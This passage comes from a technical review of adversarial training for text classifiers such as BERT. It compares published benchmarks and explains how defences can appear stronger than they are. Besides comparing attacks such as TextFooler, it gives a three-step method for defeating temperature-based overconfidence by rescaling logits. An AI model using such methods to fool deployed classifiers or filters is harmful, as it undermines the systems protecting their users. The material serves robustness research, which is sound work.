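Earlier papers had found that embedding-space training barely improved robustness. Li and colleagues attributed the small gains to the small size of the shifts. Researchers had mostly chosen the radius, which limits the size of the shifts, for its effect on clean accuracy, and a typical value was 0.01. Yoo (2021) likewise observed in *Towards Improving Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models* that most recent work on adversarial training for text had studied generalisation instead of defence.

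FreeLB++ removes the projection that FreeLB uses to keep the perturbation inside a norm ball. Without this projection, the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation, so FreeLB++ also takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

To isolate the effect of the radius, Li and colleagues varied it on AG News. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Radius | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
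|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Training with a larger perturbation radius roughly doubled the accuracy of PGD-trained models under TextFooler attack and raised that of FreeLB-trained models by half. Accuracy on clean text stayed within half a point of 95%. Removing the limit on perturbation size gave the same results as a radius of 1, because the perturbations never got that large.

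This is good evidence for their reply. It also shows that most of the gap between PGD and FreeLB++ in the main comparison comes from differences in settings. PGD scored 24.8% there and FreeLB++ 51.5%, but PGD reaches 45.2% with a large radius. The extra steps account for a smaller part of the gap, raising FreeLB from 45.8% to 51.5%.

BERT-Attack is an exception, at least for FreeLB, which did no better against it with a larger radius. More steps also stop helping at some point. For FreeLB++, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30. Li and colleagues suggest that too many steps produce embeddings too unlike the original text to be useful for training.

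### Two ways to make a defence look better

SAFER, DNE and ASCC each rely on a list of synonyms, and in the papers that introduced them, the attacker used the same list as the defender. Li and colleagues gave the attacker and defender different lists, though the attacker's list still included about 70% of the words on the defender's list and, for those words, 73% of the defender's synonyms. They then repeated the test on AG News with one shared list.

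| Defence | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so each method loses more than half of its gain when the attacker has a separate list. A real attacker can use any words, so the lower figures are more realistic.

A change to how SAFER combines its predictions had an even larger effect. SAFER can average the scores the model gives to the altered copies, or it can let each copy vote for a label and report the share of votes. Switching from averaging to voting raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. The same switch raised the accuracy of a version of RanMASK that hides 5% of the words from 21.5% to 68.6%.

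Li and colleagues attribute this to how the attack searches. TextFooler keeps a substitute if it lowers the score of the correct label. Suppose a swap lowers the average score over 100 copies from 0.95 to 0.85. With averaging, the attacker sees the drop and builds on it. With voting, all 100 copies may still get the correct label, so the score stays at 1 and the attacker has no reason to keep the swap. A combination of swaps that fools the classifier may well exist, but TextFooler no longer sees the drops in score that would lead to it.

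The version of RanMASK that hides 90% of the words gained less from voting, rising from 37.9% to 47.9%. Its masked copies differ much more from each other, so their votes are probably less uniform and reveal more to an attacker. Li and colleagues recommend averaging for showing that a defence works, because the literature had no effective attack on voting.

### The case for A2T

The best evidence for input-space training comes from Yoo and Qi's experiments with A2T. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on four datasets, then ran four attacks whose examples were not in the training data. One attack, BAE, hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. Another, PSO, tries many altered texts at once and moves them towards the most damaging ones. It takes its substitute words from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units.

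The table gives attack success rates against BERT, first after ordinary training and then after A2T.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

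With RoBERTa included, A2T lowered the attack's success rate in 30 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but the median reduction was only about 6% of the original rate. Every reduction on IMDB was at least 12%, while none on SNLI reached 6%. IMDB has the longest texts, so adversarial training can evidently help even when a text can be altered in many ways.

With A2T, clean accuracy rose in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% for BERT on IMDB, and the largest drop was 0.4 points. Accuracy on text from a new source also rose in six of the eight.

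Yoo and Qi also tried a version called A2T-MLM, in which BERT proposes the substitutes from context. It reduced clean accuracy in all eight combinations, by as much as three points for RoBERTa on SNLI. A word that fits the context can mean something quite different, since "good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences. Both versions search for text that the model gets wrong, so the search alone can't explain the drop in accuracy. The wrong-label explanation from the theoretical arguments looks stronger here than it did in the comparison with back-translation.

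### A different result for A2T and back-translation

Altinisik and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with seven other versions in 2022, using four attacks (TextFooler, BAE, PSO and A2T). The table shows five of the eight. The attack success rates are averages over the four attacks, and the last two columns give accuracy on Yelp after training on each film-review dataset.

| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Yelp accuracy, trained on IMDB | Yelp accuracy, trained on MR |
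|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 91.24% | 87.06% |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 91.50% | 87.77% |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 89.97% | 83.62% |
| A2T-MLM | 49.2% | 57.2% | 89.15% | 81.79% |
| Embedding-space PGD | 66.2% | 60.5% | 92.11% | 88.16% |

On IMDB, back-translation had the lowest average attack success rate, although it involves no attack on the model. Even the A2T attack succeeded less often against back-translation (36.4%) than against A2T training (51.1%). On MR, all eight versions fall between 56% and 62%, so no method made much difference.

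The paper's abstract and conclusion don't quite agree. In the abstract, Altinisik and colleagues say that both data augmentation and input-space training lead to better robustness. In the conclusion, they rank input-space training above augmentation, but the IMDB averages contradict that ranking. They attribute back-translation's success to the length of the IMDB reviews, which makes it easier to produce good and varied examples.

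Yoo and Qi had also tested back-translation, with less success. On IMDB, it reduced the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, while A2T training reduced it to 12.7%. They limited back-translation to about as many new examples as A2T used. Altinisik and colleagues back-translated every training text, which may explain why the method worked better for them.

The results for A2T itself are harder to reconcile. Both teams trained BERT on IMDB with it and measured these success rates:

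| Attack | Yoo and Qi: ordinary | Yoo and Qi: A2T | Altinisik and colleagues: ordinary | Altinisik and colleagues: A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 59.5% | 51.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 80.6% | 86.5% |

In the second experiment, A2T hardly protected the model against the attack used in training and made it more vulnerable to TextFooler. Altinisik and colleagues used Yoo and Qi's published training settings. They describe their model as BERT-small, but its clean accuracy was only half a point below that of Yoo and Qi's BERT, so a weaker model probably doesn't fully explain the different results. The rest of the explanation is unclear, but at the least, A2T's large gains on IMDB depend on some detail of the experiment not included in the published settings.

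### What the training costs

A2T is also expensive. Altinisik and colleagues measured how long each method took to train BERT for four passes over the data.

| Training | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Embedding-space PGD | 158 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Back-translation | 211 minutes | 66 minutes |
| A2T | 1,601 minutes | 449 minutes |

Nearly all of A2T's extra time goes into the search for adversarial examples. At about 6 seconds per review, attacking 20% of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews before each of three passes takes

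$$0.2 \times 25{,}000 \times 3 \times 6\ \text{s} = 90{,}000\ \text{s}$$

or 25 hours. Ordinary training adds a little over an hour, which brings the total close to the measured 27 hours. Attacking every review before each pass would take about five days. With TextFooler as the training attack, at about 17 seconds per review, even the 20% setting would take three days.

Back-translation takes less compute because it produces its examples once, before training starts. Embedding-space training replaces the search with gradient steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Three steps only doubled the training time here. FreeLB++, the version that worked best, takes 30 steps on AG News, so it could need up to 30 times as much compute as ordinary training. The usual argument that embedding-space training needs little compute may therefore not apply to it.

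### Why the studies disagree about embedding-space training

Li and colleagues found that PGD reduced TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 88.8% to 72.3%. In the experiment by Altinisik and colleagues, the success rate rose with PGD from 80.6% to 94.7%, probably because their shifts were too small. They limited the shift to 0.003 and took three steps.

The radius test on AG News partly supports this. With a radius of 0.01, PGD brought accuracy under TextFooler to 21.8%, barely above the 19.1% of undefended BERT. A radius of 0.003 should improve accuracy even less, if the two papers measure the radius the same way.

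However, a shift too small to matter should leave a model about as vulnerable as ordinary BERT, and this model was clearly more vulnerable. Small shifts can also work, since PGD's 16-point gain on IMDB in the main benchmark seems to come from the small radius that earlier papers used. The attack wasn't unusually strong either, since it succeeded less often against undefended BERT than Li and colleagues' version did.

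The results for individual attacks point to another possible cause. These are the success rates from Altinisik and colleagues' experiment, before and after PGD training:

| Attack | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.5% → 43.0% | 33.8% → 20.9% |
| BAE | 68.8% → 61.0% | 52.1% → 52.9% |
| TextFooler | 80.6% → 94.7% | 82.1% → 87.8% |
| PSO | 46.4% → 66.2% | 79.8% → 80.7% |

Only A2T became clearly less successful on both datasets. It is also the only one of the four attacks that uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace. PGD training may have made those gradients less useful for finding vulnerable words without making the model more robust to replacing them. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why a model could resist A2T better and do worse against TextFooler.

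A third comparison used larger shifts and still found little benefit. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) trained several models with the default settings of the software that Li and colleagues released. For PGD, these are five steps of 0.03 and a radius of 1. The steps can move the embeddings by at most 0.15, so the radius has no effect. A shift of 0.15 is still larger than the 0.1 that had worked well on AG News.

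Wang and Lin ran TextFooler and TextBugger on the whole test set of SST-2, another collection of one-sentence film reviews. The table shows accuracy under attack. DeBERTa is a newer relative of BERT.

| Model | TextFooler: ordinary | TextFooler: PGD | TextBugger: ordinary | TextBugger: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.59% | 8.73% | 28.08% | 34.27% |
| RoBERTa | 7.80% | 8.79% | 31.52% | 34.21% |
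| DeBERTa | 8.57% | 8.73% | 39.65% | 38.88% |

Adversarial training improves robustness by about two points or less under TextFooler. It helps BERT more under TextBugger, but PGD does not help DeBERTa under either attack. Methods that adjust a model's confidence did best in this benchmark, though they can also interfere with an attack's search.

Much of the contrast with the 45.2% that PGD reached on AG News is probably because Wang and Lin left the attacks at their default settings, without the cap on changed words that Li and colleagues had imposed. The texts are also shorter and the task is different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

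Another limit is the number of synonyms that TextFooler may try for each word. *MaskPure* (2024) shows its effect on BERT's accuracy under attack, using figures from earlier work.

| Dataset | Synonyms per word | No defence | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 12 | 5.3% | 30.2% | 24.9 points |
| IMDB | 50 | 0.9% | 7.3% | 6.4 points |
| AG News | 12 | 29.5% | 40.1% | 10.6 points |
| AG News | 50 | 16.5% | 20.1% | 3.6 points |

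With the longer list, FreeLB's gain shrinks by about two thirds or more. Embedding-space training seems to make adversarial examples harder to find without removing most of them. The query counts in Li and colleagues' benchmark are consistent with this. TextFooler queried undefended BERT 488 times per IMDB review and FreeLB++ 1,026 times.

The small radius explains why some versions of embedding-space training gained little, and weak attacks explain why others appeared to gain a lot. Neither explains why Altinisik and colleagues' model got worse.

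### Moving the shift to a later layer

A follow-up paper by Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, offers a different reason for the small gains. It starts from a conjecture that real data lies on a low-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of a network's internal vectors. Shifts that stay on the surface resemble ordinary data, and training on them mainly improves clean accuracy. Shifts that leave the surface take the model into regions where its behaviour is undefined, and training on them mainly improves robustness.

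They then estimated the surface's dimension at each layer. In BERT and RoBERTa, this dimension is high at the first layer relative to the size of the space, so a shifted embedding tends to stay on the surface. This would explain why adversarial training improves robustness less in these models than in image models (by about 10% on AG News, against 40% on CIFAR-10), and why it leaves their clean accuracy unchanged or slightly better. In image models and in language models that generate text, such as Llama 2, the relative dimension is lowest at the first layer.

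SMAAT shifts the vectors at the layer with the lowest dimension, which is the last one in BERT and RoBERTa. This reportedly improved BERT's robustness by 8.6% on AG News, 15.7% on IMDB and 28.8% on Yelp. SMAAT takes 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, because the gradients for the shift don't have to pass through the whole network.

The gains fit the explanation but don't confirm it. A shift at the last layer acts almost directly on the output scores, so the training could also be changing how confident the model is. Attacks such as TextFooler rely on those scores, so a change in confidence could make them less effective for reasons unrelated to the shape of the data.

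### Comparisons on other models and attacks

Tests on other kinds of text model have also given mixed results. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tested defences on a classifier that detects machine-generated text. Without a defence, the A2T attack succeeded 45.47% of the time. Virtual adversarial training, an embedding-space method, reduced this to 29.12%, but a variant that treats each token separately raised it to 54.64%. When people disguised the text instead, both methods made the detector easier to fool than it was without a defence.

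Some further support for input-space training comes from Hou and colleagues (2023), cited in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on models that link images and text. They solved the inner maximisation with existing attacks on real words, which significantly raised accuracy under several attacks. Training on changes to single characters also improved robustness to attacks of that kind.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report a much larger gain on a smaller network. An input-space method called ATFL raised a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack from 0.2% to 72.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.1%. Each word had at most eight nearby substitutes, which makes this a much easier test than TextFooler with 50.

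Bouri and Saoud's results for BERT illustrate why controlled comparisons are still rare. They report 90.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack on IMDB for their own defence, which penalises sensitivity to changes in the input, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++ and 26.0% for PGD. The FreeLB++ and PGD figures match those Li and colleagues measured on 1,000 reviews with their own limits on the attack, whereas Bouri and Saoud ran it at its default settings on 500. The default attack is probably harder to resist, so the mismatch may even put their method at a disadvantage, but it makes the size of the method's lead hard to interpret. They also report 9.5% for SAFER, which Li and colleagues measured at 39.5%.

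*MaskPure* also mixes results from different attack settings. Its IMDB column lists FreeLB at 7.3% and FreeLB++ at 45.3%, but the FreeLB++ figure matches the one from Li and colleagues' capped attack. FreeLB scored 29.4% under that attack, so more than half of the apparent gap comes from the difference in settings.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (February 2026) made a broader comparison, covering models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. It tested adversarial training at several strengths to see whether more training brought more robustness. Neither embedding-space PGD nor training on token swaps chosen with gradients reliably helped against attacks that insert content into a text. Adversarial training often maintained or improved the models' performance on their ordinary task.

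Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains and made some ranking models less robust. Back-translation is a form of paraphrasing, so its strong result on IMDB may not carry over to other tasks.

Nearly all of these comparisons use small models. BERT has 109 million parameters, and the largest model in Wang and Lin's benchmark has 567 million. They left out generative models such as Llama 3 8B because these classified unaltered text less accurately in preliminary tests. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cautions that experiments with a fixed amount of computation and a handful of model sizes support only limited conclusions. A larger model, or more computation for the attacker or defender, could drastically change attack success rates.

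## Checks on whether the measured gains are real

All of these comparisons rely on attacks that can miss adversarial examples or change a text's correct label. Researchers have found both problems in published results.

### How extreme confidence hides adversarial examples

TextFooler chooses words by how far each change lowers the score of the correct label. The classifier computes these scores from its logits, the raw numbers that its last layer produces for each label. If $l_c$ is the logit for label $c$, the score is

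$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the top score towards 1, and a higher one brings the scores closer together. Neither changes which label scores highest, so the model gives each text the same label at any temperature, and its adversarial examples stay the same.

With two labels, only the margin $m$ matters, which is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". The positive score is then $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$. Suppose the review of the portrait of an old fisherman has a margin of 4, and that the changes below have these effects:

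| Text | Margin | Positive score, $T=1$ | Positive score, $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.982 | about $1-e^{-400}$ |
| "warm" deleted | 3 | 0.953 | about $1-e^{-300}$ |
| "touching" deleted | 1 | 0.731 | about $1-e^{-100}$ |
| Both words replaced | −0.5 | 0.378 | about $e^{-50}$ |

At the normal temperature, deleting "touching" lowers the score by 0.251 and deleting "warm" lowers it by only 0.029, so the attack starts with "touching". At $T=0.01$, the larger of the two drops is about $4\times10^{-44}$. Computers usually store these scores with about seven significant digits, so the first three scores round to 1. The ranking is then arbitrary, and the attack can't use the scores to find a first swap that brings it closer to a flipped label. The adversarial example in the last row still works, since the model labels it negative at both temperatures.

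Raina and colleagues took DeBERTa models trained in the ordinary way and made them overconfident by lowering the temperature after training. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4% on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (also called MR) and from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News. They also compared TextFooler's word rankings for the normal and overconfident film-review models. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The majority voting that helped SAFER and RanMASK probably worked in a similar way, by hiding small changes from the attack.

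### A training method that causes it by accident

Training can unintentionally have the same effect as changing a model's temperature setting, which is not a defence. Raina and colleagues found this in DDi-AT, an embedding-space version of a method that Latorre and colleagues developed for images in 2023. DDi-AT computes several adversarial shifts for each text and combines their gradients into one update of the weights. It also rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each update.

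Rescaling gradients to a fixed length caused the DDi-AT model's unusually high confidence. Its average confidence was 99.97% on clean film reviews and 99.91% on adversarial ones, compared with 97.08% and 86.04% for the ordinary model. When Raina and colleagues instead shortened only unusually long gradients, as is common in ordinary training, DDi-AT's confidence fell to almost exactly the ordinary model's levels. This is probably because gradients normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, which slows training, whereas gradients of a fixed length keep changing the weights and raising confidence.

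An attacker who can read the logits can undo the effect in three steps:

1. Take some clean texts with known labels and find the temperature at which the model's scores fit those labels best.
2. Run the attack on a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
3. Give the resulting texts to the original model. Temperature never changes the model's answers, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original.

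The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes before and after this correction. The augmentation examples came from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words.

| Training | Standard attack | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Data augmentation | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Ordinary, fixed gradient length | 47.2% | 18.8% |
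| PGD, fixed gradient length | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |

DDi-AT appeared to triple the model's robustness, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the attacker corrected the temperature. Ordinary training with a fixed gradient length and no adversarial examples produced most of the same apparent gain.

The usual methods passed the check, but their gains were small or absent to begin with. PGD and FreeLB gained about two points, and ASCC did worse than ordinary training. FreeLB's results had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across training runs, so its gain could be due to chance. Augmentation did better against the attack used to generate its examples, raising accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 37.4%.

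The gains differ a lot by dataset. PGD, FreeLB and ASCC raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.6% to between 44% and 50%. On tweets sorted by emotion, ordinary training scored 5.8% and all four usual methods scored slightly lower. The attacks in these tests did not use rescaling, although rescaling made no difference to the same methods' scores on film reviews.

DDi-AT can also bring a real gain, which the illusion hides. The version in the table takes three gradient steps to find each shift. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.1% before rescaling and 23.1% after. Another version, with seven steps and more shifts per text, scored 31.7% before rescaling and 29.9% after, compared with 20.4% for ordinary training. A developer who saw only the scores before rescaling would have chosen the three-step version, which is less robust.

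Raina and colleagues tested FreeLB, with five steps of size 0.03, but not FreeLB++, so their results don't show whether the gains Li and colleagues measured for FreeLB++ would remain after rescaling. There is some reason to expect they would, because plain FreeLB passed the check and extra steps reduced the illusion in DDi-AT. However, the larger shifts in FreeLB++ could affect the model's confidence in ways these tests don't cover.

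### When the check itself fails

Fitting the temperature to clean texts, the simple way to rescale a model's outputs, sometimes fails to reveal that its robustness has been overestimated. A very high temperature makes a model extremely underconfident, which also disrupts attacks, though less than overconfidence does. In that case, fitting the temperature to clean texts left accuracy under TextFooler at 21.9%. Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage and found that the true figure was at most 17.8%. This search takes many more runs of the model, and the operator of an online service might notice the unusual queries.

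Platt scaling, a more flexible correction that adjusts each label's scores separately, did worse and gave unstable results. For the underconfident model, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 70.3%, which made the illusion of robustness much larger. Low accuracy after rescaling therefore proves that adversarial examples exist, but high accuracy may only mean that the rescaling failed.

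Another check is to test the model on adversarial examples made against a different model. Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug to make examples against the ordinary model, and DDi-AT classified 48.5% of them correctly. When they ran DeepWordBug directly on DDi-AT without rescaling, DDi-AT's accuracy was higher, at 66.7%. A direct attack has more information and should lower accuracy at least as much, so this result suggests that the attack's search was failing. A direct attack with rescaling cut accuracy to 22.9%, so the borrowed examples can reveal a problem but not its full size.

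### Robust overfitting

A model can also learn to resist attacks on its training texts without becoming much more robust on new ones. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT on SST-2 for up to 100 passes with three embedding-space methods: FreeLB, TAVAT (which shifts each token separately) and InfoBERT (which adds penalties based on information theory). All three used ten gradient steps to find each shift.

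The loss on attacked training texts fell to zero within a few passes, while the loss on attacked test texts rose from the start. To see what the models had learned, Zhu and Rao attacked the training texts again from new random starting points. The FreeLB and TAVAT models still classified nearly all of them correctly, but accuracy fell sharply when the new attack took more than the ten steps used in training. Zhu and Rao conclude that the models had memorised the adversarial training data and overfitted to an attack of that strength.

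Test loss can rise without the model making more mistakes. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the loss on that text is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$. If it becomes more confident in its mistake and the probability drops to 0.001, the loss triples to 6.9, but the text still counts as one error. Some of the rise may therefore reflect overconfidence, which could also interfere with attacks that rely on the model's scores.

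The common remedies for overfitting didn't work here. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, did not stop the rise in test loss. Very strong dropout, which switches off most of the network's units at random during training, made the loss fall but also kept accuracy low.

These curves all come from attacks on embeddings. Zhu and Rao ran TextFooler only on finished models, and the table shows accuracy under that attack.

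| Training | BERT on SST-2 | DeBERTa on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| FreeLB | 8.9% | 26.0% |
| TAVAT | 14.6% | 25.6% |
| InfoBERT | 6.3% | 27.5% |

The SST-2 figures correspond to 61, 78, 127 and 55 correct answers out of 872. TAVAT's gain is too large to be chance, but FreeLB's 17 extra correct answers may be chance.

The pattern matches Raina and colleagues' results, in which embedding-space training gained either nothing or about two points on one-sentence film reviews, but 12 to 18 points on AG News. The small gain that Wang and Lin found for BERT on SST-2 also fits. The same training may help more on news because the topic of a news item usually depends on many words, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on one or two.

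It is less clear how much robust overfitting keeps these gains small. When Zhu and Rao added flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a set level, the test loss under embedding attacks no longer rose for any of the three methods. Yet TAVAT's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 14.6% to 11.2% on SST-2, so preventing overfitting to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee more robustness to another.

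### Whether altered texts keep their meaning

Attacks can also make a model seem less robust than it is by changing a text's meaning. Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning and grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found many cases where it preserves neither. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then labeled the review negative instead of positive, as many readers would.

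Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the earlier attack, had reported that people found the altered texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues think the choice of question affects the ratings, because two long passages that differ by a few words look "similar" even if those words reverse the meaning.

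In half of TextFooler's cases, the altered text also had more grammatical errors than the original. People shown a mix of original and altered film reviews correctly told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most of the attacks it tested fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the original label.

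One source of the problem is the lists from which attacks choose their words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS had made in AG News items. Only 20% used a synonym for the word's sense in that sentence, while 75% used a synonym for a different sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some sentences, but not in "I highly recommend it". They also examined the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word in TextFooler's embedding table. Of these, on average, about one was a synonym in any sense, and only 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense.

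These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Chiang and Lee used software to identify each word's sense, and such software makes mistakes. WordNet also draws very fine distinctions between senses, so a synonym for a neighbouring sense may still fit the sentence.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) instead asked people about single substitutions. Raters saw a short stretch of text with the changed word highlighted and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

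| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 | Estimated share of attacks that preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

Hauser and colleagues calculated the values in the last column. They count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If each substitution is independently valid with probability $p$, an attack with $i$ substitutions is valid with probability $p^i$. They average this probability over the number of substitutions each attack makes. With $p = 0.24$, an attack that changes two words has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance.

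The formula treats substitutions in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true but argue that it makes their estimate generous, partly because people probably tolerate several changes less well than one. However, the estimate could be too low if valid substitutions cluster in texts that are easy to reword. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would have only valid substitutions and the rest none, so 24% of the attacks would be valid rather than 4%.

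Changing a text's meaning does not necessarily change its correct label. A news item about football is still about sport even if several of its words are badly chosen, so most of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues reject could still produce adversarial examples. The high agreement between people's labels in Jin and colleagues' check of film reviews also supports this.

How strict the standard should be depends on what the attacker wants. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a pirated document to get it past a filter. Its readers know the text has been tampered with and don't mind, as long as they can understand it.

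### What happens under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues tested how much TextFooler depends on poor substitutions by tightening its limits. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum similarity between sentences to 0.98, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. People then agreed, on average, that the changes preserved meaning. The table shows attack success rates against BERT, including on MNLI, a task like SNLI.

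| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it while keeping the other two limits raised the attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%.

A weak search is probably not the main reason for the low success rates. To test whether the greedy search fails when it has fewer words to choose from, Morris and colleagues replaced it with the genetic algorithm. On MR, the success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the number of queries per review went from 27 to more than 4,000.

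The strict limits exclude some legitimate attacks. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted a number of substitutions that scored below these similarity thresholds, so a perfect filter would let more attacks succeed. Even so, undefended BERT is probably much more robust to real synonyms than the usual benchmarks suggest. If only about a tenth of attacks on MR succeed, a defence can prevent errors on at most about a tenth of the reviews BERT gets right.

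### A stricter definition of success

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as successful only if it meets three conditions: the model's answer becomes wrong, the correct label stays the same, and a separate detector does not flag the text as altered. The detector is a BERT model trained to tell unaltered texts from ones that TextFooler has changed. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of unaltered texts on MNLI and 0.8% on AG News.

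They applied five attacks to 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, using 100 texts each from MNLI and AG News. For GPT-2 XL on MNLI, TextFooler's success rate fell from 94.9% under the usual definition to 6% under theirs. DeepWordBug's average success rate fell the least on MNLI, but it still dropped by 51.5 points there and by 20.3 points on AG News.

Invalid texts, whose correct label the attack had changed, explain only part of this decline, and the detector accounts for much of the rest. On MNLI, three of the attacks changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, and BAE did so more often. On AG News, the rate was between 11% and 32%, depending on the attack. The detector caught over three quarters of altered AG News texts from every attack except BAE.

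The detector's contribution is also easy to overestimate, because the attacks searched only for texts that fooled the classifier. A real attacker who knew about the detector could look for texts that fooled both. The 6% figure therefore applies to attackers who ignore the detector, and it is weak evidence of how robust GPT-2 XL itself is.

Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether a text's correct label had changed, and they estimate that it is wrong 10–20% of the time. Its mistakes could therefore account for most of the 11% rate of changed labels on AG News, but not for most of the 40% rate on MNLI.

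### How invalid examples distort the measured gain

Invalid examples affect the measured benefit of a defence less predictably than they affect a single model's score. The table gives two invented cases, each with 100 attacked texts that the model originally classified correctly.

| Case | Valid examples found | Invalid examples found | Attack fails | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
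| A, before training | 60 | 35 | 5 | 95% |
| A, after training | 20 | 70 | 10 | 90% |
| B, before training | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| B, after training | 20 | 10 | 70 | 30% |

In case A, adversarial training removes two thirds of the valid adversarial examples. The attack keeps searching until it finds a swap that changes the text's meaning. The model correctly changes its answer, but this is counted as a successful attack. The measured success rate therefore barely changes, and a good defence appears ineffective.

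In case B, the model learns to keep its label however the text is altered. It now calls a "baffling" film positive because it learned to treat such swaps as harmless. The attack's measured success rate falls by 50 points, but the model does no better against valid examples, and it now misclassifies 50 altered texts that it used to classify correctly.

Input-space training on poor substitutions risks case B. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts in which they had replaced important words with random neighbours from an embedding table, choosing new replacements for every batch. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on short Yelp reviews, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But they estimate that only about 4% of successful TextFooler attacks preserve meaning. A large part of this gain could therefore be on texts whose meaning the attack had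 changed, and their experiment doesn't show how many of those also needed a new label.

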